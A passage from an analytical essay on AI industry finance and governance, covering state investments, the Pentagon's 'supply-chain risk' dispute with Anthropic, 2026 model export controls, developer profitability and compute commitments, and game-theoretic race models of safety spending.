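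| MGX | xAI, December 2024 and January 2026 | Part of rounds of $6 billion and $20 billion | A small stake, now in SpaceX |
| Qatar Investment Authority | Anthropic, September 2025 | Part of a $13 billion round | A small stake |
| MGX | Anthropic, February 2026 | Part of a $30 billion round | A small stake |
| Humain (Saudi Arabia) | xAI, February 2026 | $3 billion | A small stake, now in SpaceX |

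None of these stakes gives a state much say in how the company is run. Emirati investors helped lead OpenAI's $11 billion round in autumn 2026, but the whole round bought less than 1% of the company at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. At Anthropic, the founders can outvote everyone else on most questions.

Data centres are probably worth more to these governments than shareholder votes. In May 2025, OpenAI announced that G42, an Emirati company that helped found MGX, would build a one-gigawatt data centre for it in Abu Dhabi. That November, xAI agreed to use a 500-megawatt data centre that Humain would build in Saudi Arabia. Neither deal was formally a condition of the investments, but the same governments were behind the investments and the data centres. A data centre brings in rent and gives local companies a nearby supply of computing power. In a crisis, the government could also seize a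 data centre on its territory, but it couldn't seize a Delaware company in which it holds shares.

These data centres need American chips, though, and the US government decides who may import them. Under a preliminary agreement in May 2025, the Emirates could reportedly buy up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, about a fifth of them for G42. The Emirates also promised to invest in American data centres.

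OpenAI justified its foreign data centres, including one in an absolute monarchy, as a way to spread "democratic" AI before authoritarian countries could spread their own. In a memo to staff that WIRED published in July 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, acknowledged that Gulf investment would probably enrich dictators, but wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was "a pretty difficult principle to run a business on". He thought the region had $100 billion or more to invest, and that Anthropic would struggle to stay at the frontier without some of it. He still opposed building large training centres there, because authoritarian governments could use the chips to gain military power.

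The distinction between taking money and handing over chips is sensible. The memo also acknowledges its main weakness, which is that a company hoping for a fund's money in the next round has a reason to keep that fund happy now. The claim that Anthropic needed Gulf money was much stronger in 2025 than after November 2026, when the company raised more than $90 billion from ordinary stock market investors.

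The US government has not announced a stake in any frontier developer, although it took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025. Nolan lists possible nationalisation among the political risks in Anthropic's prospectus.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The US military began using Claude in 2024, according to a court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic loosened its usual terms for national security customers but still barred them from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

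In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the dispute that followed, quoting at length from the appeal court's opinion. Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him three days to accept the new wording. Axios reported that Hegseth also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct private companies' production. Amodei refused on 26 February.

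Each side had a reasonable point. The Pentagon didn't want a supplier to have a veto over lawful military operations. Anthropic answered that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that a "lawful" standard would allow too much. Amodei pointed out that the government can legally buy records of where Americans go and what they read online. AI could combine those records into a detailed picture of each person's life across a whole country, which no staff of human analysts could do.

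On 27 February, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that he would label the company a "supply-chain risk", a category meant for suppliers that might spy on or sabotage the military. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified networks. Anthropic received the formal notice on 4 March, and two days later the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Claude within 180 days.

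Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, because Hegseth had used two different laws.

| | Federal court in San Francisco | Appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| First ruling | 26 March, for Anthropic | 8 April, refused to suspend the label |
| Main ruling | 27 August, struck down one label as illegal retaliation | 25 September, upheld the other by two votes to one |
| Effect | Blocks Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order that military contractors cut all ties with Anthropic | Keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's systems, including those that contractors run |
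| What comes next | The government is likely to appeal | Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case |

The San Francisco judge, Rita Lin, found that the government had punished Anthropic for its views on AI safety, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The Washington court thought the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, and that this refusal was a business decision, not protected speech.

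The Washington judges also interpreted "supply-chain risk" very broadly. The 2018 law they applied covers the danger that someone will "manipulate" a product so that it stops working. In a memo, the Pentagon argued that Anthropic could do this by changing Claude's safeguards, and cited an executive who had questioned the use of Claude in the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding and said it had no remote "kill switch". The majority replied that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the company's good intentions made no difference.

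By this reasoning, almost any frontier developer could be a supply-chain risk, because all of them retrain their models. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the law covered only deceptive acts such as sabotage, not a supplier openly enforcing its own terms. In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic complains that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The full court had not answered by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

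Anthropic says the label has cost it billions of dollars of business. That is possible even though its contract was worth at most $200 million, because many large companies sell to the Pentagon and others may not want trouble with the government. But Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the quarter after the label, so the label at most slowed its growth.

### The export-control order

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent the company a letter requiring a licence before any foreigner could use either model, even a foreign employee of Anthropic working in the United States. Anthropic had no quick way to tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone.

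The law firm Mayer Brown's analysis, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), says that an American company had reportedly warned officials about a way to bypass the models' safeguards that would let anyone use the models' full hacking abilities. If that warning led to the export-control order, a company with evidence of a flaw in a competitor's model has a new way to stop that competitor's sales.

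The government had controlled exports of chips for years, but controlling the use of a model was new. Since 2009 the Commerce Department had repeatedly advised companies that letting a foreigner use software over the internet was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over such remote access, which suggests that the department lacked it. The department also relied on a rule about military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown thought the concern about those services had a factual basis, but that there was no precedent for using the rule to restrict foreigners everywhere. One Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued.

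On 26 June the department let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after Anthropic added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. Both models were back online on 1 July, after 19 days. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a "fragile truce".

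Anthropic could sell its older models in the meantime, so it probably lost only a small part of its revenue. Its customers learned that they could suddenly lose access to a model they had built into their products, and foreign customers learned that this could happen because of their nationality.

### How voluntary is early access?

Ten days before the letter, Trump had signed an executive order creating a voluntary framework for developers to show the government their strongest models before release. Officials can have access for up to 30 days, and the order says it doesn't create a licensing system. A Lawfare article from October 2026, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, argues that the framework has become one in practice. In late June, for example, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at the government's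 request.

Suppose a new model would earn its developer $1 billion a month, and giving officials early access would delay its release by a month. If the developer refuses, an order might block the model for three months, which would cost $3 billion. The developer should therefore cooperate if it thinks the chance of such an order is above one in three. In practice a much smaller threat should be enough, because developers spend weeks testing a model before release anyway, and officials can use it during that time without delaying the release.

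Early access lets the government fix its own systems before criminals get a model that is good at hacking, and it lets officials find dangers that the developer missed. But in November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders can't tell what officials test for, or whether they treat a company that has offended the president the same way as its competitors.

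### Does a government need to outbid anyone?

The June order is the best evidence that a government can control access to a model without outbidding other customers. In an auction, the US government would have had to pay more for exclusive access to Mythos 5 than all of Anthropic's other customers together would. Instead, for five days at the end of June, only outside organisations the government had approved could use the model, and the government paid nothing for this.

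The Pentagon dispute shows the limits of that power. The government could stop Anthropic from selling Claude, but Hegseth wanted Claude without the two restrictions, and he ended up with no Claude. He never carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act. Even if he had, forcing a company to train a new kind of model is harder than forcing a factory to make more shells, because researchers can quit or do the work badly.

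Anthropic also had some bargaining power at first. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, admitted in September that the department had been "solely reliant on one model" and called this a mistake, according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months, even while telling contractors that the model was a security risk, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The 180 days ended on 2 September, and on 10 September Michael said that about 10% of the classified work had still not been moved off Anthropic.

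But that power didn't last, because Anthropic's competitors were willing to take its place. Michael said military users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok faster than both, though he had every reason to say so. An official who pays for Claude at home told Vincent that it does in 20 minutes what takes four hours on government systems, but blamed the difference mostly on government restrictions, such as not being able to build agents.

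A developer has little power over a government that can buy similar AI elsewhere. If OpenAI, Google and xAI had all insisted on Anthropic's two limits, the Pentagon would probably have had to accept them or try to force a company to drop them. But OpenAI and Google signed agreements with the Pentagon, although some of their employees filed a court brief supporting Anthropic. A developer far ahead of its competitors would have much more power, but the government would also have a much stronger reason to take control of it.

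Legal power also works best for the country where the developers are based. The Emirates can't order OpenAI to do anything in California, which is probably one reason they buy shares and build data centres. The June order cut off users in allied countries too, and their governments couldn't overrule it.

### China and its own developers

China's government finances its developers and controls them more directly. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public have had to register their models and pass a security assessment if the service could influence public opinion. This makes early review compulsory, though officials have mostly used it to control political content. City funds from Hangzhou, Zhuhai and elsewhere have invested in Z.ai, and in early 2025 the state set up a national AI fund of 60 billion yuan (about $8 billion).

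The Chinese government also influences which chips the country's developers buy. In 2025 it pressed companies to avoid some Nvidia chips so that they would use domestic ones. That year, reporters found that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports, presumably to stop them from taking what they knew abroad. Yet China lets DeepSeek and others publish their best models' parameters for anyone to download. Once a company has done that, no government can withdraw the model as the United States withdrew Fable 5.

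## Whether developers can keep the profits

AI could transform the economy and still be a poor investment for the companies that build it. This happened to the companies that laid fibre-optic cable around 2000. They correctly expected internet traffic to grow enormously, but most of the benefit went to the people who used the cables.

In the late 1990s, telecoms companies borrowed heavily to lay fibre across America and under the oceans. WorldCom, one of the largest, claimed that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician at AT&T, found that it was doubling about once a year. Engineers also learned to send many colours of light down a single fibre, so existing cables could carry far more. By 2002, companies were using only a few per cent of the fibre they had laid. Carrying extra traffic on an idle cable costs almost nothing, so its owner will accept almost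 any price. Global Crossing, once worth about $47 billion, went bankrupt that January, and investors then bought 61.5% of it for $250 million.

A sceptical investor expects AI developers to end up in the same position. Any given level of ability becomes cheap within a year or two, because followers can reach it without paying for all the discoveries, and customers can easily switch to them. The leaders have also committed to years of spending on compute, much of which they must pay for even if they don't use it, so if demand falls short they too will sell at almost any price. Shareholders could therefore lose money even if AI does everything they expected.

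### Falling prices

Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. The cost of answering PhD-level science questions with 75% accuracy fell 750-fold in less than 18 months, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents. The average rate would give a drop of less than 50-fold over the same period.

A developer that sold only last year's abilities would need customers to buy 13 times as much each year to keep its revenue steady. But developers mostly sell new abilities, whose price has fallen much less. OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for GPT-4 in March 2023. Claude Fable 5.1, a far better model, costs $50, according to the research firm Sacra (2026).

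Developers can also maintain their profits when prices fall, because their own costs are falling too. Kahn reports that Anthropic's cost of serving customers rose 135% in a year, to $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, while its revenue grew 14-fold. The cost therefore fell from about 88% of revenue to 15%. So far, Anthropic seems to have kept a good part of the savings.

A sceptic would answer that a margin like this invites competitors to cut prices. A rival with the same costs could charge half as much and still keep 70 cents of each dollar of sales. OpenAI has already been cutting prices aggressively, and Anthropic has cut some of its prices too. Developers also have to pay for the next model out of this margin. *Anthropic expects a second adjusted profit as its IPO nears* (Dina, 2026) points out that Anthropic's often-quoted margin of 80% leaves out the cost of training.

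Still, some companies make large profits while their prices fall. Amazon's cloud business has cut prices more than 100 times, and in 2024 it made an operating profit of about $40 billion on sales of $108 billion. It has only a few large competitors, and moving a big company's data to another cloud is slow and expensive. AI developers' profits probably depend on whether they can get similar protection from competition.

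### How far behind the followers are

Suppose a model costs $5 billion to develop and earns $1 billion a month, after the cost of serving customers, until a competitor offers an equally good model for almost nothing. The developer makes $3 billion if the competing model arrives after eight months, but loses $2 billion if it arrives after three.

The most likely source of such competition is open-weight models, which anyone with enough compute can run. In November 2024, Epoch AI estimated that the best of them were about a year behind the best closed models. In October 2025, it put the average lag at about three months. A rough estimate from 2026 is eight months. These estimates use different methods, so they don't show a clear trend. The gap also widens whenever a leading developer releases a new model. Benchmarks may make trailing models look better than they are if their developers trained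 them with the tests in mind.

Customers use these models for serious work. The maker of the programming tool Cursor, a large Anthropic customer in 2025, built its Composer 2.5 model on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. A company that doesn't want to send its data to China can rent Moonshot's newer Kimi K3 from American providers such as Fireworks, which, according to Sacra, will process the data on US servers without storing it.

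However, over 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models no more than six months old. If open-weight developers take eight months to catch up, most of what Anthropic sells has no open-weight equal yet, but if they take three, a large part of it does. Anthropic is probably somewhat more exposed to competition than the lag suggests, because many customers only need a model that is good enough for the job.

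Open-weight developers also have to pay for training, and they usually earn nothing when someone else runs their models. They could eventually keep their best models to themselves, or governments could restrict open-weight models that are good at hacking. Either would help the leading developers. The fibre companies couldn't expect similar relief, because their competitors' cables were already in the ground.

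### How easily customers leave

A company that uses Claude in its own software can often switch to another model by changing a few lines of code, testing the new model and rewriting some instructions. Many companies use both Anthropic and OpenAI and move work between them as new models come out, according to Sacra.

A developer can also drive customers away by competing with them. Forbes reported in November that Spellbook, which sells contract-review software to lawyers, had moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a legal product. This is a problem for the wage argument, because a developer that wants to earn a large share of lawyers' wages will be tempted to sell to lawyers directly, and customers like Spellbook will expect this.

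Usage data from OpenRouter, which lets programmers use many developers' models, offers some further evidence of switching. In one week of August, during a period of steep price cuts by OpenAI, its GPT-5.6 Luna ranked third by text processed and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 ranked ninth. But people who choose OpenRouter presumably like to switch, and a cheap model can process a lot of text without earning much.

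Few of Anthropic's customers are locked in by contract. At the end of September, the company had $13.8 billion of contracted future revenue, up from $10.8 billion in June but less than two and a half months of sales. Kahn reports that Anthropic now offers lower prices to businesses that commit to a minimum spend for several years. These deals would make its income safer, but it has to give up some profit to get them.

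Agents may be harder to replace than chatbots. A company that lets Claude work for hours on its own has to connect it to internal files and software, decide what it may access, and write instructions for recurring jobs. The company would have to redo some of that work to switch to another model. But Anthropic, Claude's developer, created the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI to other software, which lets a competitor's model use many of the same connections.

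Anthropic's older customers have greatly increased their spending, so there has been no mass departure, but its growth slowed in the same quarter that OpenAI's business revenue doubled. Easy switching seems to make developers' profits unstable rather than eliminate them, because a developer that loses sales over a disappointing model can win them back with the next one.

### How much compute Anthropic has promised to buy

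Anthropic's compute bill shrank quickly as a share of its revenue until the second quarter of 2026, and then it rose again:

| Quarter | Compute as a share of revenue |
|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | 251% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 145% |
| First quarter of 2026 | About 70% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 48% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 58% |

Dina (2026), in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*, puts the third-quarter compute bill at $9.9 billion. About half of that went to expensive short-term compute, which Anthropic blames for its operating loss. For the higher price of short-term compute to explain the whole rise from 48% to 58%, long-term compute would have to be about a third cheaper than short-term. That is plausible, and it would make the rise temporary if Anthropic can replace the short-term contracts with long-term ones.

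The same accounts imply a total compute bill of about $8.9 billion for the first half of the year, so Kahn's figure of $9.7 billion for research compute alone must be too high. It probably includes researchers' pay.

The bigger worry is how much Anthropic has promised to spend in future. Published totals range from $417 billion to $900.9 billion, although all come from versions of the same prospectus. The lowest, reported in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026), is for future leases of compute and infrastructure. The total was $518 billion in a September draft, according to *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026). The highest comes from the 10 November amendment, which *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes.

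| Total | Version of the prospectus | What it counts | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $542–567 billion | 26 October | The $417 billion, plus capacity that starts between 2028 and 2031 | Forlini |
| $630 billion | 26 October | Seven contracts for cloud services and equipment | Tully |
| Up to $750 billion | 26 October | At least $475 billion of cloud services, plus leased chips | Kahn |
| $895.4 billion | 2 November | Anthropic's own total of purchases and leases, including those that haven't started | Rijo |
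| $900.9 billion | 10 November | The same, updated | EconoTimes |

The October totals differ because reporters added up the contracts themselves and made different choices about what to include. Anthropic's own total is the best one to use. However, it leaves out another $150–175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under agreements with no fixed price, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026).

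Anthropic probably can't cancel 70–76% of its commitments. Tully found that $441 billion of the $630 billion (70%) was non-cancellable. Of the $895.4 billion, $213.8 billion is conditional or cancellable, which leaves $681.6 billion (76%). The SpaceX agreements, worth up to $120.5 billion, probably make up more than half of the $213.8 billion.

Even a contract that Anthropic can't cancel doesn't always lead to a payment. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) notes that Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses their computers, but pays only as they deliver the capacity. If a data centre is late, Anthropic pays later.

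### A break-even example

About $451.6 billion of the $900.9 billion falls due between October 2026 and the end of 2030, an average of $106 billion a year. The rest stretches to 2045, at about $30 billion a year. Suppose Anthropic's compute bill is a steady $106 billion a year until 2030. In the third quarter, its other costs, such as staff and sales, came to about a third of revenue, leaving out a one-off charge for donations. If they stay at a third:

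break-even revenue = compute bill ÷ (1 − other costs as a share of revenue) = $106 billion ÷ ⅔ = $159 billion a year

Anthropic's third-quarter sales were equivalent to $68 billion a year. The table shows what happens if sales stay at that level or grow by 50% a year.

| Year ending in September | Revenue if it grows by 50% | Profit or loss | Revenue if it stalls | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
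| 2027 | $102 billion | −$38 billion | $68 billion | −$61 billion |
| 2028 | $153 billion | −$4 billion | $68 billion | −$61 billion |
| 2029 | $230 billion | $47 billion | $68 billion | −$61 billion |
| 2030 | $344 billion | $123 billion | $68 billion | −$61 billion |

Growth of 50% a year would be a sharp slowdown for Anthropic, which grew 47% in its latest quarter. At 50% a year, it would need to spend about $42 billion of its savings over the first two years, and then it would be very profitable.

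A stalled Anthropic could also survive for several years. It had about $132 billion of cash and short-term investments at the end of September and received roughly $118 billion in November. If it lost $61 billion a year, it would run out of money around the end of 2030, just as its known commitments become much smaller. If a price war halved its revenue to $34 billion, the money would last about three years.

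Shareholders would be disappointed, because they would own a company that had spent $250 billion and stopped growing, and they had expected much better when they bought their shares. At a discount rate of 10% and with no further growth, the company would need to earn $150 billion a year to justify a valuation of $1.5 trillion. In the table's fast-growth case, Anthropic's profits fall slightly short of that even in 2030. With the nearly $200 billion of sales that Anthropic reportedly hopes for by the end of the decade, it would earn only about $27 billion.

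The example could overstate or understate Anthropic's compute costs. Anthropic could end the SpaceX agreements early, and it owes $70.7 billion in the first year, well below the average. But if its sales grew fivefold, it would almost certainly rent more compute. In the table, it earns $3.24 for each dollar of compute by 2030, compared with $2.08 in its best quarter so far. It could reach $3.24 if running models keeps getting cheaper and competition doesn't force it to pass the savings on to customers.

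Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that a company with too little compute loses customers to its competitors, while one with too much may not be able to pay for it. He said Anthropic plans for growth near the 10th percentile of its forecasts, so it sees only about a one-in-ten chance of doing worse. This is prudent if the forecasts are good, but Anthropic has never been through a downturn that could inform them.

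Some of Anthropic's lenders have asked for more protection than that. Banks and the investment firm Blackstone are funding a new company that will buy Broadcom's chips and lease them to Anthropic. Dina reports that Broadcom has agreed to absorb losses on the $63 billion deal if Anthropic defaults. Lenders earn no more if Anthropic does very well, so they have more reason than shareholders to worry about the stalled case.

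### Investors in the autumn of 2026

AI shares fell on 8 October, after the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was much lower than investors had believed. They fell more sharply on 5 November, when the Nasdaq Composite, an American share index with many technology companies, dropped 5.5%. That left it about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web. Over October and November, an index of chipmakers' shares lost a quarter of its value.

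Reuters reported that investors were worried about financing and about returns on AI spending, which is close to the sceptic's case. They also worried that the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow the construction of data centres. All these fears affect share prices, so we can't infer from the fall how much investors doubted that developers would keep their profits. The fall was also small compared with the fibre bust, when the Nasdaq lost more than three-quarters of its value in two and a half years.

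On 6 November, the day after the big drop, investors sent OpenAI $11 billion, after it had scaled back the round and cut the valuation it was asking for. Deutscher reports that up to $9 billion more could follow, but a total of $20 billion would still be only a sixth of what OpenAI raised in March. The company also had a slow first half. It reportedly has more than $665 billion of commitments for chips and data centres, about 13 times its annualised revenue. Anthropic's ratio is about the same, but it is publicly known to have much more cash.

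The smaller round suggests that private investors had become more careful about OpenAI, but not that they thought it was failing, since they still invested at a valuation 47% higher than in the spring. The round may also have been smaller because OpenAI wanted only enough money to last until it sells shares to the public in 2027.

Less than two weeks later, investors bought more of Anthropic than it had planned to sell. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed the day before the company set its price, offered 825 million shares. Anthropic sold 980 million at a price above its proposed range, raising a third more than 825 million shares would have raised at the middle of that range. Ortutay (2026) notes in *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83* that several technology companies had recently withdrawn their share sales and that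 Nvidia had just lost its chief executive.

This is good evidence that investors were choosing between AI companies and hadn't abandoned the industry. It is much weaker evidence that Anthropic is worth $1.5 trillion. The public bought only about 6% of the company, so the most enthusiastic buyers could set the price of all the shares. One existing shareholder had reportedly suggested a valuation closer to $1 trillion. The sale also didn't end the wider slump, since the Nasdaq was slightly lower on 4 December than after the drop a month earlier.

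The buyers made one of the sceptic's predictions less likely to come true soon. In the stalled case, the money Anthropic raised in November would cover almost two years of losses, giving the company time to build another model that customers can't yet get more cheaply elsewhere.

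## What race models and experiments say about safety spending

Developers that can lose sales within months to a better model have a strong reason to hurry. Safety spending, which includes the money, staff, compute and time that go into making models less likely to cause harm, usually slows them down. For example, a chip that is testing one model for dangerous behaviour can't be training the next one.

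Researchers have been building simple mathematical models of this choice for more than a decade. They are useful for working out what makes a race more or less dangerous, and some of the results are hard to guess in advance. The models can't predict how likely a disaster is, because each starts from an assumption about that.

### A leader with a rival close behind

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

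A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much the team minds losing. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, they know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without letting the other team overtake it. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, and its expected payoff is then about s − Δ. If the follower accepts defeat, it gets s × (1 − e). It will therefore accept defeat as long as

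s × (1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e

So the leader chooses safety of Δ/e, its lead divided by the level of enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, the leader chooses safety of 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%. With the same lead and enmity of 0.5, safety rises to 0.6 and the chance of disaster falls to 40%. If enmity is 0.3 or less, the leader can be completely safe.

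The stakes that AI companies hold in each other would reduce enmity (e) only slightly. If Google minded losing to Anthropic only because of the money, its 13.7% stake would lower e from 1 to about 0.86. With the same lead of 0.3, the chance of disaster would fall from 70% to 65%.

Fear of a disaster may not be enough to make real developers careful. *Competitively Irresponsible* (2025) argues that a high degree of recklessness persists even when every player values winning much less than avoiding being wiped out, provided that recklessness is very effective at winning the race.

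### When teams know more about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also found that the race is safest when the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. They drew each team's capability at random between 0 and some maximum. A higher maximum means that skill matters more, compared with cutting corners. At an enmity of 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Maximum capability | Nobody knows any capabilities | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
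|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two | 8 | 0% | 2.1% | 12% |
| Five | 8 | 0% | 1.6% | 27% |

When all teams know each other's capabilities, a leader with a close rival cuts its precautions however capable both are. If each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams cut precautions. The winner is then dangerous only if all the teams are weak, which is less likely with five teams than with two, so the risk in that column falls from 2.1% to 1.6%. Otherwise, extra teams either raise the risk or leave it at zero.

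Frontier developers sell their models and publish test scores, so they are probably closest to the last column, although they know less about the models their rivals haven't released. Later work is more favorable to openness. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, found that information about rivals can raise or lower risk, depending on what the rivals learn about the gap between them. A leader that discovers it is far ahead has less reason to cut corners. According to Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, revealing capabilities reduces risk in that model except in very hostile races where cutting corners almost guarantees victory.

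### The hazard externality

Armstrong and colleagues measured safety on an abstract scale, while Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, uses months and shares of compute. In Gan's model, three developers each divide their compute among serving customers, research that makes models more capable, and safety research. When they race, the shares are 45%, 50% and 5%. In the main version the safety share stays at 5%, so a developer that wants to go faster takes compute away from serving customers.

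The model covers the period between an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Compute doubles every six months, and better models make research more productive. Safety knowledge builds up over time, and a year's worth cuts the danger at every later level of capability by about 64%. A slow developer therefore reaches each dangerous level better prepared but spends longer there.

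A catastrophe at any one of the three developers destroys the future profits of all of them. Suppose those profits are worth $1 trillion to each developer, and one could speed up in a way that raises the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. The expected loss is $30 billion, but only $10 billion of it falls on the developer that speeds up, so it will go ahead if it expects to gain more than that. The other $20 billion is the hazard externality, the part of the danger that a developer creates for others and therefore ignores.

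Developers also hurry because finishing first improves their chance of winning a large commercial prize. In Gan's main case, a one-year head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by about 2.5. As in a patent race, though, when one developer's odds improve, its rivals' odds get worse.

Gan combines these motives in a "hurdle", which is how much an extra month of delay must reduce the danger before a developer will accept it. The danger here is cumulative hazard, H, where the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H) and e is the mathematical constant. A 75% chance corresponds to H = 1.39. With N developers, a monthly discount rate r, a contest strength κ, and a prize that makes up a share π of the industry's value:

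hurdle = r + (N − 1) × r + κ × (N − 1) × π = 0.25% + 0.50% + 7.5% ≈ 8.3% a month

Of the hurdle, 0.25% comes from ordinary impatience for profits, 0.50% from the hazard externality, and 7.5% from the contest. A rule that fixed the same research share for everyone would lower the hurdle to 0.25%, because it would account for the danger to all three developers and prevent any of them from using speed to take the prize from the others.

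| Case | Compute for capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two developers race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five developers race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three developers, but speed doesn't help win the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
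| Common rule with no such limit | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule in the last row is the best one for the developers themselves, because Gan leaves out losses to anyone else. Even after discounting for the long wait, the three companies together would be worth more than three times as much under the rule as in the race, so in this model shareholders who owned all three should want a speed limit. The limit would probably be stricter if it were set to include everyone else's losses too.

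A developer that slows down alone achieves much less. If one of the three adopted the 0.06% research share, its rivals would slow only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 57%. That reduction is a little over a quarter of what the common rule achieves.

### Why audits don't slow the race

In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House that provides for safety audits but does not limit the speed of AI development. Gan finds that such audits could reduce the danger without slowing development, because reaching advanced AI early would remain just as profitable.

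If auditors got every developer to put 25% of its compute into safety instead of 5%, the developers would raise capability research from 50% of compute to 75%, leaving none to serve customers. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. That 21-percentage-point fall would be a very good result for an audit, but with the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the chance would be 4%.

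The developers speed up because better safety makes each month of delay less valuable to them. They also speed up if safety research becomes 25% more productive. At their old speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%, but because they go faster, it falls only to 66%.

Gan also considers what would happen if every developer published its discoveries immediately. Nobody could get ahead, so the developers would slow to the same pace as under the common rule. This would be very hard to arrange, because a developer could publish late or withhold its best ideas, and foreign rivals could use whatever it did publish.

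### How much depends on the inputs

The risk figures are inputs to the scenario, not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He assumed that racing developers would put 50% of their compute into capability research, then set the strength of the contest to produce that share rather than measuring it. Impatience and the hazard externality account for only 0.75 of the 8.3 percentage points, so the contest had to account for the rest. The conclusion that developers race mainly for the prize therefore follows largely from the assumed research share.

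The contest's share of the gap between the race and the common rule also depends on the order in which Gan removes the causes. The contest accounts for 91% of the gap if it is removed first, but only 39% if the hazard externality is removed first. The two causes multiply each other because a developer that counts only a third of the danger gives every private benefit of speed three times the weight.

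If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the common rule lowers it to about 4%, and the contest accounts for 44% of the gap on average, down from 65%. If the full-speed chance is below about 12%, no contest strength can reproduce the assumed research share, because impatience and the externality alone would push developers past it. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5–10%, below that limit, but expects the right number for this model to be higher than a general estimate because developers in the model go through the most dangerous period at full speed.

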